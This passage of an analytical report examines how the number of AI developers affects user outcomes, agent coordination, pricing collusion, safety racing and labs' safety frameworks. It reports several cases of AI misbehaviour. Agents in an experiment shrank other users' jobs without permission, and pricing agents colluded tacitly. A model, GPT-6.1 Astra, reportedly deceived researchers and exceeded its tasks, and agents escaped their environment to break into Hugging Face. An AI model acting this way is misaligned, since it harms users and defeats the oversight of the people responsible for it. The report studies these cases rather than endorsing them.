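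*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested such a vote. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent. The models therefore provided some variety, but a user would have needed another way to tell which one was right, such as looking up the statute.

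Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring. They had 20 models from five companies rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. Simulated firms with the same opening then each interviewed the top quarter of applicants on their list. If all firms use one model, they interview the same people, and 75 percent of applicants get no interview. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3 percent would get no interview. When 20 firms used different models, about 20 percent got none, though some of those applicants may have been unsuitable.

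In this simulation, variety among models mattered much more than variety among developers. Firms that used different models from one company left out somewhat more applicants than firms that chose from all 20 models, but the increase was much smaller than when every firm used the same model.

When each firm could hire only one person, applicants who found jobs tended to get employers they preferred more if all firms used one model, because the favoured applicants received many offers and could choose. With one shared model, sending 30 applications instead of one also made applicants only about twice as likely to get a job, compared with seven times as likely if firms ranked people at random. That helps people who don't have time to apply everywhere. Firms made the best hires when they used the latest models from different companies, and the worst when they all used one model.

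### Similar answers to open questions

Multiple-choice questions have a right answer, so it isn't surprising when models agree on them. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied requests with many good answers, such as writing a motto or a metaphor. They gave 100 real requests to 25 models and collected 50 answers per request from each model. To compare the answers, they used a program that turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. Two answers have a similarity of 1 when their lists point in the same direction.

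Different models' answers to the same request had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, while answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of iPhone cases. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced exactly the same motto for a self-help page. When Jiang and colleagues asked for a metaphor about time, most answers compared it to a river.

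Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that the comparison with unrelated requests is too easy, because two people who both write a metaphor about time will naturally use some of the same words. They therefore compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, so a score in that range doesn't show that two models had the same idea.

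This objection doesn't explain all of the original effect. Between 20 and 32 percent of the pairs with different ideas had a similarity above 0.8, compared with 61 percent or more of the pairs that Jiang and colleagues measured. Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 new metaphors about time from 15 Google, Anthropic and OpenAI models. A river appeared in 80.5 percent of them, so choosing among the three labs gave users little variety on this request.

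Neither group compared the models with people, who might also choose the river very often. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment by Wenger and Kenett that made this comparison and found that models' answers to creative tasks were much more alike than people's.

Users can get more variety by changing the request. When Schaeffer and colleagues told the models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, the most common idea accounted for about 35 percent of the answers they could classify, down from 48 percent. But the number of different ideas didn't clearly increase, and more answers were too obscure to classify. A lab that wanted to stand out could build such instructions into its product without training a new model.

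### One agent for a group, or one for each user

In the studies so far, users who shared a model lost variety or independent judgement. Agents that share a resource have a different problem, which is that individually good decisions can add up to a bad result. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent serving a whole group with a team of agents, one for each user. It tested up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in 77 scenarios, usually running each arrangement 20 times per scenario.

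The scenarios came from four settings. In the first, 4 to 16 researchers share a computing budget too small for all their jobs. In the second, four programmers want to add changes to shared software before a deadline, but there isn't time to test every change. In the third, urgent patients need appointments at a fully booked clinic, so the agents have to reschedule routine patients. In the fourth, a group shares a food order or a holiday booking, and one user makes a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish.

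The table shows average results for Claude Opus 5, with agents in the teams able to send each other messages.

| Setting | Measure | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Software changes | Value of changes added in time, as a share of the best plan | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% |

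In the fourth setting, the single agent honoured the user's request about twice as often as the teams did. Without messages, teams sharing the computing budget achieved only 7 percent of the best possible value. But at the clinic, where agents could also see shared patient notes, Claude Opus 5 teams did better without messages (81.0 percent) than with them (69.5 percent).

The teams failed for different reasons in different settings. In the computing budget setting, no agent took charge of deciding which jobs mattered most. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 percent. In the group order setting, agents often paid before reading their messages. Another agent had almost always sent the request to the agent placing the order, but the buyer had received it before paying in only 47 to 67 percent of cases.

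Agents from different developers also treated their teammates differently. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' computing jobs without permission 3.9 to 7.1 times per run on average. Claude Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times and Claude Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, because the score is the total value of finished jobs and doesn't reflect whether each user would have agreed. A single agent could also score well by finishing the most valuable jobs and neglecting a user whose work mattered less, much as a shared model can neglect the 40 users who want caveats.

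Separate agents don't necessarily do worse than a single agent. In the clinic experiment, Paliskara and colleagues told every agent to insist on a same-day visit, use information that arrived through other callers and finish the booking before ending the call. Success for Claude Opus 5 teams rose from 70.5 to 95.3 percent, compared with 84.3 percent for the single agent, which didn't get these instructions. For group orders, they reran cases in which teams had failed. When the software stopped agents from paying before they had read their messages, 73 percent of the reruns succeeded, compared with 46 percent without that rule.

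The experiment probably also made the single agent's job easier than it would be in real life, because the agent had every user's preferences and the users' requests left room for compromise. Two companies negotiating a contract wouldn't want to tell the same agent the worst terms they would accept. Separate agents also give each user an agent that represents only them, and a measure of the group's total result can't capture the value of that representation.

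Identical agents can also do worse as a group because they tend to make the same choice. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents had to choose between two services without seeing each other's choices. Service A could complete six jobs and service B two, so the group could complete eight at most. The agents had identical instructions, and some groups also learned that a job had succeeded at A. If all nine then chose A, they completed six jobs and left B idle. Without a coordinator, agents can do better by choosing partly at random than by all choosing the service that looks best. If each agent had chosen A with a probability of 81 percent, the group would have completed 7.3 jobs on average.

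### Pricing agents that avoid competing

AI agents that set prices for competing sellers can collude without exchanging a message. Suppose four shops each use such an agent. If every agent expects a price cut to start a price war, they may all keep prices high. Economists call this tacit collusion. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) showed that it can happen when two GPT-4 agents compete for 300 rounds. The researchers told the agents to maximise long-run profit and said nothing about cooperating, but prices soon rose above the competitive level.

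Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested whether mixing developers prevents this. Four sellers set prices for 200 rounds using small, cheap models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek, and Lee ran each combination 20 times. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05. Keeping prices high meant giving up an immediate gain, because each seller earned 0.20 per round at the monopoly price but could have earned 0.34 by cutting its price to 1.50 while the others held theirs.

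Lee measured collusion by how far average profit had moved from the competitive level towards the monopoly level:

index = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A similar index for buyers is 1 if they do as well as under competition and 0 if they do as badly as under monopoly.

| Models used by the four sellers | Developers | Average price | Profit index | Buyers' index |
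|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four DeepSeek | 1 | 1.51 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| Four Claude | 1 | 1.91 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Four Gemini | 1 | 2.29 | 0.72 | −0.19 |
| Four GPT | 1 | 2.62 | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Two Claude, two Gemini | 2 | 2.08 | 0.92 | −0.01 |
| One of each | 4 | 1.41 | 0.02 | 0.94 |

Buyers did best when each seller used a different developer's model, but models from two developers were not reliably better for buyers than models from one. Sellers using Claude and Gemini together colluded more than sellers using either alone, while four DeepSeek agents stayed fairly close to competition. The GPT sellers earned low profits because their prices drifted so high that many buyers left the market, not because they competed.

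Lee attributes much of this to the models' opening prices. Gemini always started at 3.00 and Claude at 2.50. Both lowered their prices during roughly the first 30 rounds and then mostly stopped reacting, so prices stayed where they were. With one seller of each kind, the others pulled prices down further before the market settled. Gemini raised prices the most but profited less than Claude or DeepSeek, because sellers with slightly lower prices took some of its customers.

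The result for four developers is only suggestive. After Lee corrected for having tested seven mixtures, it remained statistically significant by one test but not by another, and none of the two-developer mixtures had a clear effect. Lee also describes an earlier experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, in which pairs of models from different developers colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. Larger models that reason for longer may behave differently from the cheap ones Lee used.

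The number of sellers also affects prices. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, ran most of their experiments on DeepSeek-R1. Prices were 22 percent above the competitive level with two agents, 36 percent with three, 11 percent with four and 3 percent with five. Having more sellers might therefore be enough to break up collusion, even if they all bought their pricing agents from the same developer.

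Keppo and colleagues also found that two agents on the same model colluded less when their owners gave them different instructions or data. If one agent cared about long-term profit and the other about immediate profit, the price increase fell from 22 to 10 percent. If only one had good data on its rival's past prices, the increase fell to 7 percent. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one made almost no difference, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed.

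How a company sets up its agents can matter just as much. In experiments by Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (*How language model agents reshape price competition*, 2026), agents that saw their rival's past prices and set a new price every round could keep prices high. Agents that saw only a summary of their own profits, and periodically set a range of possible prices, moved towards competitive prices. A developer that supplied most sellers could therefore raise or lower prices in many markets by changing its pricing tool's default settings.

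Lee cites evidence from real markets that is consistent with this concern, though it comes from older pricing software. Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations and found that where two stations competed, profit margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had.

### Developers, models and agents

The numbers of developers, models and agents can change separately. One developer can sell several models, and thousands of agents can run on one model. The experiments vary these numbers in different ways.

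| Experiment | Developers in one test | Models in one test | Agents or firms in one test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues' hiring simulation | 1 to 5 | 1 to 20 | Up to 30 |
| Paliskara and colleagues | 1 | 1 | 1, or one per user (4 to 52) |
| Keppo and colleagues' main tests | 1 | 1 or 2 | 2 to 5 |
| Lee | 1, 2 or 4 | 1, 2 or 4 | 4 |

Users could therefore get the advantage of a single agent in *Worse Together* even in a market with many developers. A clinic could choose a booking agent from any lab, and every patient could use it, whichever assistant they had at home. A dominant developer might make coordination easier, because everyone's assistant would already run on its systems. But the rule against paying before reading messages was part of the ordering software, so a platform could apply it to agents from any lab.

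Lee varies the number of developers while keeping the number of sellers fixed, but each developer supplies only one model, so the effects of more developers and more models are hard to separate. Only Kim and colleagues compare several models from one company with models from several companies, and they found that the number of developers made little difference.

None of these experiments puts agents from several developers in charge of a shared resource for users with different aims. Such a group might spread out better than identical agents do. It might also work badly if one lab's agents take over jobs that another lab's agents leave alone, which the behaviour of the GPT and Claude agents suggests could happen. A useful test would repeat the clinic experiment with the same number of agents, first using five models from one developer and then five models of similar accuracy, each from a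 different developer.

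## Game theory on how the number of developers affects safety

The number of developers may also affect how careful each one is. Testing a model for dangerous behaviour takes time, and a rival can use that time to get ahead. Economists study this pressure with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. They can use their models to work out when having more developers is dangerous, but not how likely an AI disaster is, because the inputs are assumptions.

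### A race between teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, set out the best-known model, which a journal published in 2016. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has an ability, c, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to a maximum, µ. Each chooses a level of care, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Care slows a team down, so its score is:

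score = c − s

The team with the highest score builds its AI first. The AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works safely, 1 − e if a rival's does, and 0 if there is a disaster. The number e measures hostility. A team doesn't mind who wins when e is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose µ and e are both 1. A team with no rivals wins whatever it does, so it gains nothing by reducing safety. It chooses complete safety, and there is no disaster.

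Now a second team enters, and neither knows its own ability or the other's. If both choose a care level of 0.8, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. If one team drops to 0.7, it wins 59.5 percent of the time and its expected payoff rises to about 0.42. The other team has the same reason to cut. Cutting stops helping at 0.5, where each team's expected payoff is 0.25 and a team that cut further to 0.4 would expect only 0.24. The chance of disaster is then 50 percent, and both teams are worse off than at 0.8.

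With n teams, the level of care at which cutting stops paying is:

s = µ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

Five teams would choose 0.2, for an 80 percent chance of disaster. If two teams were half as hostile, they would choose complete safety.

Armstrong and colleagues also study teams that know their own ability and teams that know everyone's. The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated with their formulas, for teams with a hostility of 0.5.

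| What each team knows | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, five teams | µ = 5, two teams | µ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own ability | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's ability | 42% | 67% | 9.7% | 21.9% |

The race is safer when µ is large, because ability then matters more than cutting corners. More hostility between teams makes the race more dangerous. Adding teams usually does too, except when µ is large and each team knows only its own ability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

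The race is more dangerous when teams know how capable they and their rivals are. A team that learns it is weak cuts corners on safety to compensate, and a leader that learns a rival is close does so to stay ahead, while teams without this information don't cut corners for either reason.

### Luck, and harm from the losers

In this model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Emery, Park and Trager (2022) add luck in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, so a higher score only improves a team's chances. Cutting corners then helps a team less, and the race becomes safer in most cases.

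Luck can also reverse the result on information. Teams have less reason to compete when they learn they are far apart in ability, and more when they learn they are close. Emery and colleagues find that the second effect is stronger only when a small lead nearly decides the race. Otherwise, the race is safer when teams know each other's abilities than when each knows only its own.

They also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. The more the losers' care matters, the more dangerous the race becomes. Losers tend to be weaker teams that cut more corners, and each team is tempted to rely on the others' precautions. This matters for AI because fast followers are only months behind the leaders, so several developers could have a dangerous model at about the same time. But the analysis covers only two competitors and doesn't show how quickly the danger grows with each new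 one.

### Dividing resources between speed and safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, they put a larger fraction into speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

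A firm that drops out still suffers if a rival causes a disaster. Dziuda says in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* has a similar result, which it calls the "cancellation effect".

If there are fewer firms than the critical number, giving each one more computing power can lower the risk, because they use some of it for safety, but above that number it raises the risk. Limits on chips could therefore make a concentrated industry less safe.

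Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts numbers on a race through the period in which AI goes from automating AI engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. Labs that finish earlier have better odds of winning a commercial prize, and a catastrophe at any lab ruins all of them. A lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the danger by at least:

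Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of labs, and r is the monthly discount rate, or how much a lab prefers earlier profits. The prize's share of the industry's value is π, and κ measures how much an early finish improves a lab's odds. The first term grows with N because a lab that slows down bears the full loss from its delay but removes only part of the danger, which is a third when there are three labs. The second term grows with N because there are more rivals to take the prize from.

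With three labs, a discount rate of 0.25 percent, a κ of 0.075 and a π of 0.5, the two terms are 0.75 percent and 7.5 percent. The threshold for a single rule that bound every lab would be only 0.25 percent.

| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rule for every lab | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Three labs, no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
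| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The 75 percent is an assumption that Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Gan also sets κ so that three labs spend half their computing power on capability. If the starting risk is 25 percent instead, the common rule still lowers it, to 3.8 percent. These figures also assume that the industry's total danger at any given speed doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each extra lab adds its own danger, labs may slow down as the field grows, but the total risk still rises as the number of labs goes from one to five.

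Slowing down helps here because safety researchers keep learning in the meantime. Without that learning, a slower race would only prolong exposure to dangerous models. When safety research becomes more productive, the labs respond by speeding up, which offsets part of the benefit. A 25 percent gain in productivity lowers the risk from 75 to 66 percent, whereas it would fall to 63 percent if the labs kept their old speed.

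### When safety makes a better product

In all of these models, care puts a team at a disadvantage in the race. But some safety work also makes an AI system more useful, for example by making it follow instructions more reliably. Suppose each unit of care in the two-team example lowers a team's score by only half a unit, because the improvement in its product makes up the other half. Reducing care then gives a team half as much advantage, and both teams choose complete safety. With five teams, each would choose a care level of 0.4, and their risk would fall from 80 to 60 percent.

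*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies ordinary accidents, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving a customer bad legal advice. In its setup, one developer supplies a model to several competing companies. Accidents cost those companies money, and both they and the developer can pay for extra safety training.

Competition pushes the companies to spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profit, because a company with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from the others. Under Tsoy's formulas, if doubling the safety data halves the cost of accidents, five companies with very similar products would each aim for about twice as much data as they would jointly choose. But competition also shrinks each company's sales, which reduces how much it saves by being safer, so each of the five would still aim for about a quarter less data than a company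 with a market to itself.

The developer may spend too little on safety. Suppose extra training costs it $10 million and saves each of five customers $3 million. The training is worth doing because it saves $15 million in total, but if the developer can recover only half of that through higher fees, it gets $7.5 million back and doesn't do the training. Fines for accidents would raise spending on safety, though very strict rules could make the developer leave the market.

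Tsoy excludes catastrophes, where the argument for competition is weaker. Customers can notice when one chatbot gives worse advice than another, but they can't easily judge which developer is less likely to lose control of its next model.

### Cooperation between rivals

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes careful AI development as a collective action problem, in which every company may prefer that all of them be careful, but each gains by being less careful than the rest. The paper leaves open how the number of developers affects the problem.

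When companies compete repeatedly, they can punish one that cuts corners if they find out. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race over many rounds in which teams share each round's income in proportion to their speed. If outsiders discover that a team is careless, it earns nothing that round. Suppose a careless team works twice as fast as a careful one. Against one careful rival, it gets two thirds of the income instead of half, so it earns more on average by being careless unless the chance of discovery is at least 25 percent. Against four careful rivals, it gets a third instead of a fifth, and the threshold rises to 40 percent. This calculation leaves out accidents and the prize for finishing first.

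*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can adjust their speed of AI development at any moment. Full speed is 1, and safety research advances at a slower speed, g. There is no danger until a firm's AI gets ahead of safety research. After that, a disaster could end both firms' profits at any time. A firm's profit rises with its own progress at a rate α and falls with its rival's progress at a rate β.

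If the danger is constant once a firm gets ahead of safety research, the firms can't sustain a safe pace when that danger is below (1 − g)(α − β). When it is above (1 − g)α, they can, and permanent racing is no longer stable. Between the two thresholds, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

For example, if g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. Suppose the danger is 0.7 and the discount rate is 3. For each unit of current profit, a firm's future is worth 0.40 if both keep to the safe pace and 0.37 if both race. Both prefer the safe pace, but a firm that expects its rival to race will race too. They can avoid racing if each promises to keep to the safe pace as long as the other does, and to race forever if the other races.

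Such a promise works badly if firms can hide their progress. The longer a firm can keep a new model private, the larger the lead it can build before its rival reacts. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator could help by reporting on unreleased models. In *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper on firms that can stop for good, they found that poor monitoring leads to a war of attrition, in which each firm holds out hoping the other will stop first.

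A promise by one lab to slow down reduces the risk much less than a common rule. In Gan's three-lab case, if one lab slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals reduce their research share only from 50 to 35 percent. The risk falls to 57 percent, and this drop is about a quarter of what the common rule would bring. If every lab instead published its findings at once, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, however, labs publish late and keep their best methods private.

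### Whether a single developer would be careful

The lone team in Armstrong and colleagues' model is perfectly safe because of two assumptions. It loses nothing by taking care, since it has no rival and doesn't mind waiting, and a disaster would destroy everything it values. Gan's labs, however, do mind waiting. With one lab, Gan's formula reduces to r, the same as under the common rule, so a lone lab would still accept a 6 percent chance of catastrophe to earn its profits sooner.

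Even that lab counts only its own losses. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion can spend $1 billion to lower the chance of a $1 trillion accident from 2 to 1 percent. The public would gain about $10 billion on average. The developer can't lose more than it is worth, so it would gain at most $0.5 billion on average and wouldn't spend the money. Making it legally liable for the full damage wouldn't help, because it couldn't pay. Compulsory insurance might help, as might fining carelessness before an accident happens.

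In the same example, a dominant developer worth $500 billion would gain $5 billion and pay for the work. A monopolist may therefore be more careful than a small competitor because it has more to lose. This reasoning applies only to accidents that would destroy the company. If a monopolist expects customers to stay after a smaller accident because they have nowhere else to go, it has less to fear from that accident than a competitor would.

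A single developer also faces less scrutiny. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out that competitors have the expertise and the motive to expose each other's failings. They may also publish safety research to look more responsible, or build safer systems if customers can tell the difference. The paper discusses a merger of all Western projects, but the same would apply to a company that had outcompeted the rest. The paper adds that teams inside one project might still race each other.

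A monopolist may also fear new rivals. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when teams know everyone's ability, the leader's care equals its lead in ability over the second team, divided by the hostility. At a hostility of 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a care level of 0.3, which means a 70 percent chance of disaster. At that hostility, it chooses complete safety only if it is at least 1 ahead. A company that has the whole market but a strong entrant close behind would therefore behave much like one of two racing teams.

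### Labs that serve separate markets

Each of these models has a parameter that would change if labs stopped competing for the same customers, though none of the economists set out to model specialised labs.

| Model | What separate markets would change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Hostility falls towards 0 | Teams stop cutting corners |
| Gan | Finishing first wins no extra prize | The risk falls from 75 to 12 percent |
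| Fudenberg and Koh | A rival's progress no longer lowers profit (β near 0) | A safe pace becomes harder to sustain |

When firms compete closely, each one's progress takes profit from the other, so as a pair they gain little by racing and lose little by keeping to a safe pace. In separate markets, each firm keeps the full benefit of its own progress. If β falls from 1 to 0.1 in the earlier example, racing is worth 0.56 to each firm and the safe pace only 0.49, so both race.

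Gan gets the opposite result because a lab in that model gains from speed only by collecting its profits sooner or improving its odds of the prize, and earns nothing extra from having a better AI model along the way. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a better AI model keeps raising profit even if the rival makes no progress. Their assumption seems closer to the enterprise market, where most spending goes to the newest models, although some of those customers are paying to keep up with their own competitors. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's separate markets race because it is profitable, not because each is forced into a race that both would like to leave. Their profits don't reflect the danger to everyone else.

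Labs with different customers today may also be heading for the same general capability. A legal lab and a video lab don't compete now, but if one of them built AGI, it could enter the other's market. They would still be racing for a prize, though perhaps a smaller one. In Gan's three-lab case, halving the prize's share of the industry's value, from 50 to 25 percent, lowers the risk from 75 to 49 percent. How much separate markets help therefore depends on how much of its market each lab could keep if another lab built AGI first. Private data and regulatory approval might protect some of it.

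Many specialised labs wouldn't be in this race because, like Cursor, they build on another developer's model. If a hundred such labs relied on two frontier developers, the race would have two competitors, and those two would still share customers.

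## Company records on how competition affects safety decisions

Developers' decisions partly test the game theory, because some show what a company gave up for safety or how it planned to respond if a rival moved first. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot all gave something up to make their models safer. Executives and departing staff also described strong pressure to move faster.

### Releases that companies cancelled, paused or changed

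In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch the following month. The company confirmed that the model had fallen short on safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In internal tests, the model reportedly ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted outside its assigned tasks (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

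The cancellation probably hurt OpenAI's business less than it might seem. The company still had new models to sell, having launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more, Sol and Luna, the week before. It also had a commercial reason to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was supposed to be much better at working without human help, but a business can't leave an agent unsupervised if it lies and exceeds its instructions.

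Pausing training is a greater sacrifice, because it delays later models as well. In August, OpenAI's agents escaped their intended environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI responded by pausing parts of its frontier development, according to *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026). OpenAI later said it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). It still released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, so it was slowing work on future models while selling new ones.

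Anthropic also slowed down. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) notes that both companies reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety. When two close rivals slow down at about the same time, each loses less ground than if it had slowed alone.

Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33 percent, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the possible improvement. Moonshot can't monitor or withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so it has to build its safeguards into the model. Removing the material doesn't seem to have hurt Kimi's general standing, since the model was still close to the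 frontier when its weights came out.

### Commercial pressure and resignations

In his February 2026 interview with Patel, Amodei said, "We're under an incredible amount of commercial pressure", and added that Anthropic's safety work made this harder. He had previously warned that if Anthropic stayed on the sidelines, it would "lose and stop existing as a company", according to *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Anthropic felt this pressure even though it had just raised $30 billion. But in these remarks, Amodei didn't name any safety measure that Anthropic dropped because of it.

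The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that some testers had only days to check new OpenAI models for dangerous abilities, compared with months for GPT-4. It said people familiar with the work blamed competition. OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient, which could explain part of the change.

Some researchers have resigned over safety. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling superhuman AI, left in May 2024 and wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In September 2026, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic because he thought it was racing OpenAI to build systems that nobody could control. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed that the danger was real and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent, but he believed Anthropic was "trying its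 best". These resignations show that some well-informed people were alarmed, but they are weaker evidence of what the typical employee thinks, because people who stay rarely publish their reasons.

None of these cases can show what the same company would have done without rivals. If OpenAI had been alone, it might have tested GPT-6.1 Astra for longer before planning a launch, or it might have released the model anyway because unhappy customers would have had nowhere else to go. The number of frontier developers hardly changed during 2026, so there is no period with fewer rivals to compare. The pauses in August and September followed serious incidents, which are a simpler explanation than any change in competition. The cases are also a biased sample, because news outlets report cancelled models but usually not shortened safety tests.

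Records of how long each lab tested each model would be more useful. If a lab usually tested for 60 days but cut this to 20 whenever a rival had just released a better model, that would be good evidence of competitive pressure.

### Safety rules that depend on rivals

Most frontier developers publish a safety framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards they will need if a model has those abilities. Several frameworks have let the company relax its rules in response to what other developers do.

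| Framework | Date | How other developers could affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 1 | September 2023 | Looser rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a catastrophe |
| Anthropic's policy, version 2 | October 2024 | Weaker safeguards possible if another developer reaches a dangerous level without equivalent ones |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, version 2 | February 2025 | Use of the safeguards may depend on whether others adopt similar ones |
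| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2 | April 2025 | Requirements may change if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Anthropic's policy, version 3 | February 2026 | Separate lists of what Anthropic will do alone and what it thinks the whole industry should do |

When OpenAI announced its clause, it wrote "we may adjust our requirements" and set four conditions. It would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, conclude that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

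The reasoning behind such clauses is that another dangerous model adds little risk if a similar one is already available. Suppose criminals can carry out ten serious attacks a year with a rival's unprotected model, and eleven if a second unprotected model is available. A lab that removes its safeguards adds only one attack. After that, the rival would prevent only one attack by restoring its own safeguards, because criminals would switch to the second model. Both labs then have little reason to be careful, although together they could prevent all eleven attacks.

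Version 3 of Anthropic's policy made the largest change by dropping a 2023 promise to stop training more powerful models if the company's safeguards weren't ready. The change came a week after Fortune published Amodei's remarks about commercial pressure. Kaplan told TIME that it made little sense to keep such commitments alone while competitors pushed ahead. This is the clearest case of a company citing competition as a reason to weaken a safety promise. A California law may also have contributed. Since January 2026, it has required large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, which makes ambitious promises riskier.

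In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a careful project that was close to building AGI and to help it instead. The commitment in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) is looser. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and other AGI developers on safety problems "before proceeding further".

### Whether one careful lab raises standards elsewhere

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that competition can also raise safety standards, which he calls a race to the top. He says that when new employees chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, it asks them to tell that to the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for a leading lab, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole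 field.

Leike's career fits this account, because he joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving OpenAI. Coxon's resignation shows that a lab can likewise lose staff who decide it isn't careful enough. But only Anthropic's rivals know why they changed their practices, and Amodei has an obvious interest in the answer.

The dates of the first safety frameworks allow a rough test.

| Developer | First framework | Government events around that time |
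|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | The UK asked labs for safety policies before its November summit |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | OpenAI had told the UK in October that it was preparing one |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | Seoul summit a few days later |
| Meta | February 2025 | Paris summit a week later |
| xAI (draft) | February 2025 | Paris summit the same week |

Anthropic published its safety framework first, as Amodei's account would predict, but government deadlines explain the later publication dates at least as well. At the Seoul summit, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks before the Paris summit, and Meta and xAI did so just in time. OpenAI is the company most likely to have imitated Anthropic, since it published only three months later. But METR had been promoting the idea to labs, so both companies could have got it from METR.

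Weaker rules may have spread in the same way. Anthropic broadened its exception for rivals' behaviour in October 2024, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI published similar exceptions within six months. The order of these exceptions is as good evidence of a race to the bottom as the order of publication is of a race to the top.

Labs' disclosures provide better evidence of imitation. OpenAI published its pre-training losses in late November 2026, and less than two weeks later Kaplan published Anthropic's, writing that he was "responding in kind". No law required either company to do this.

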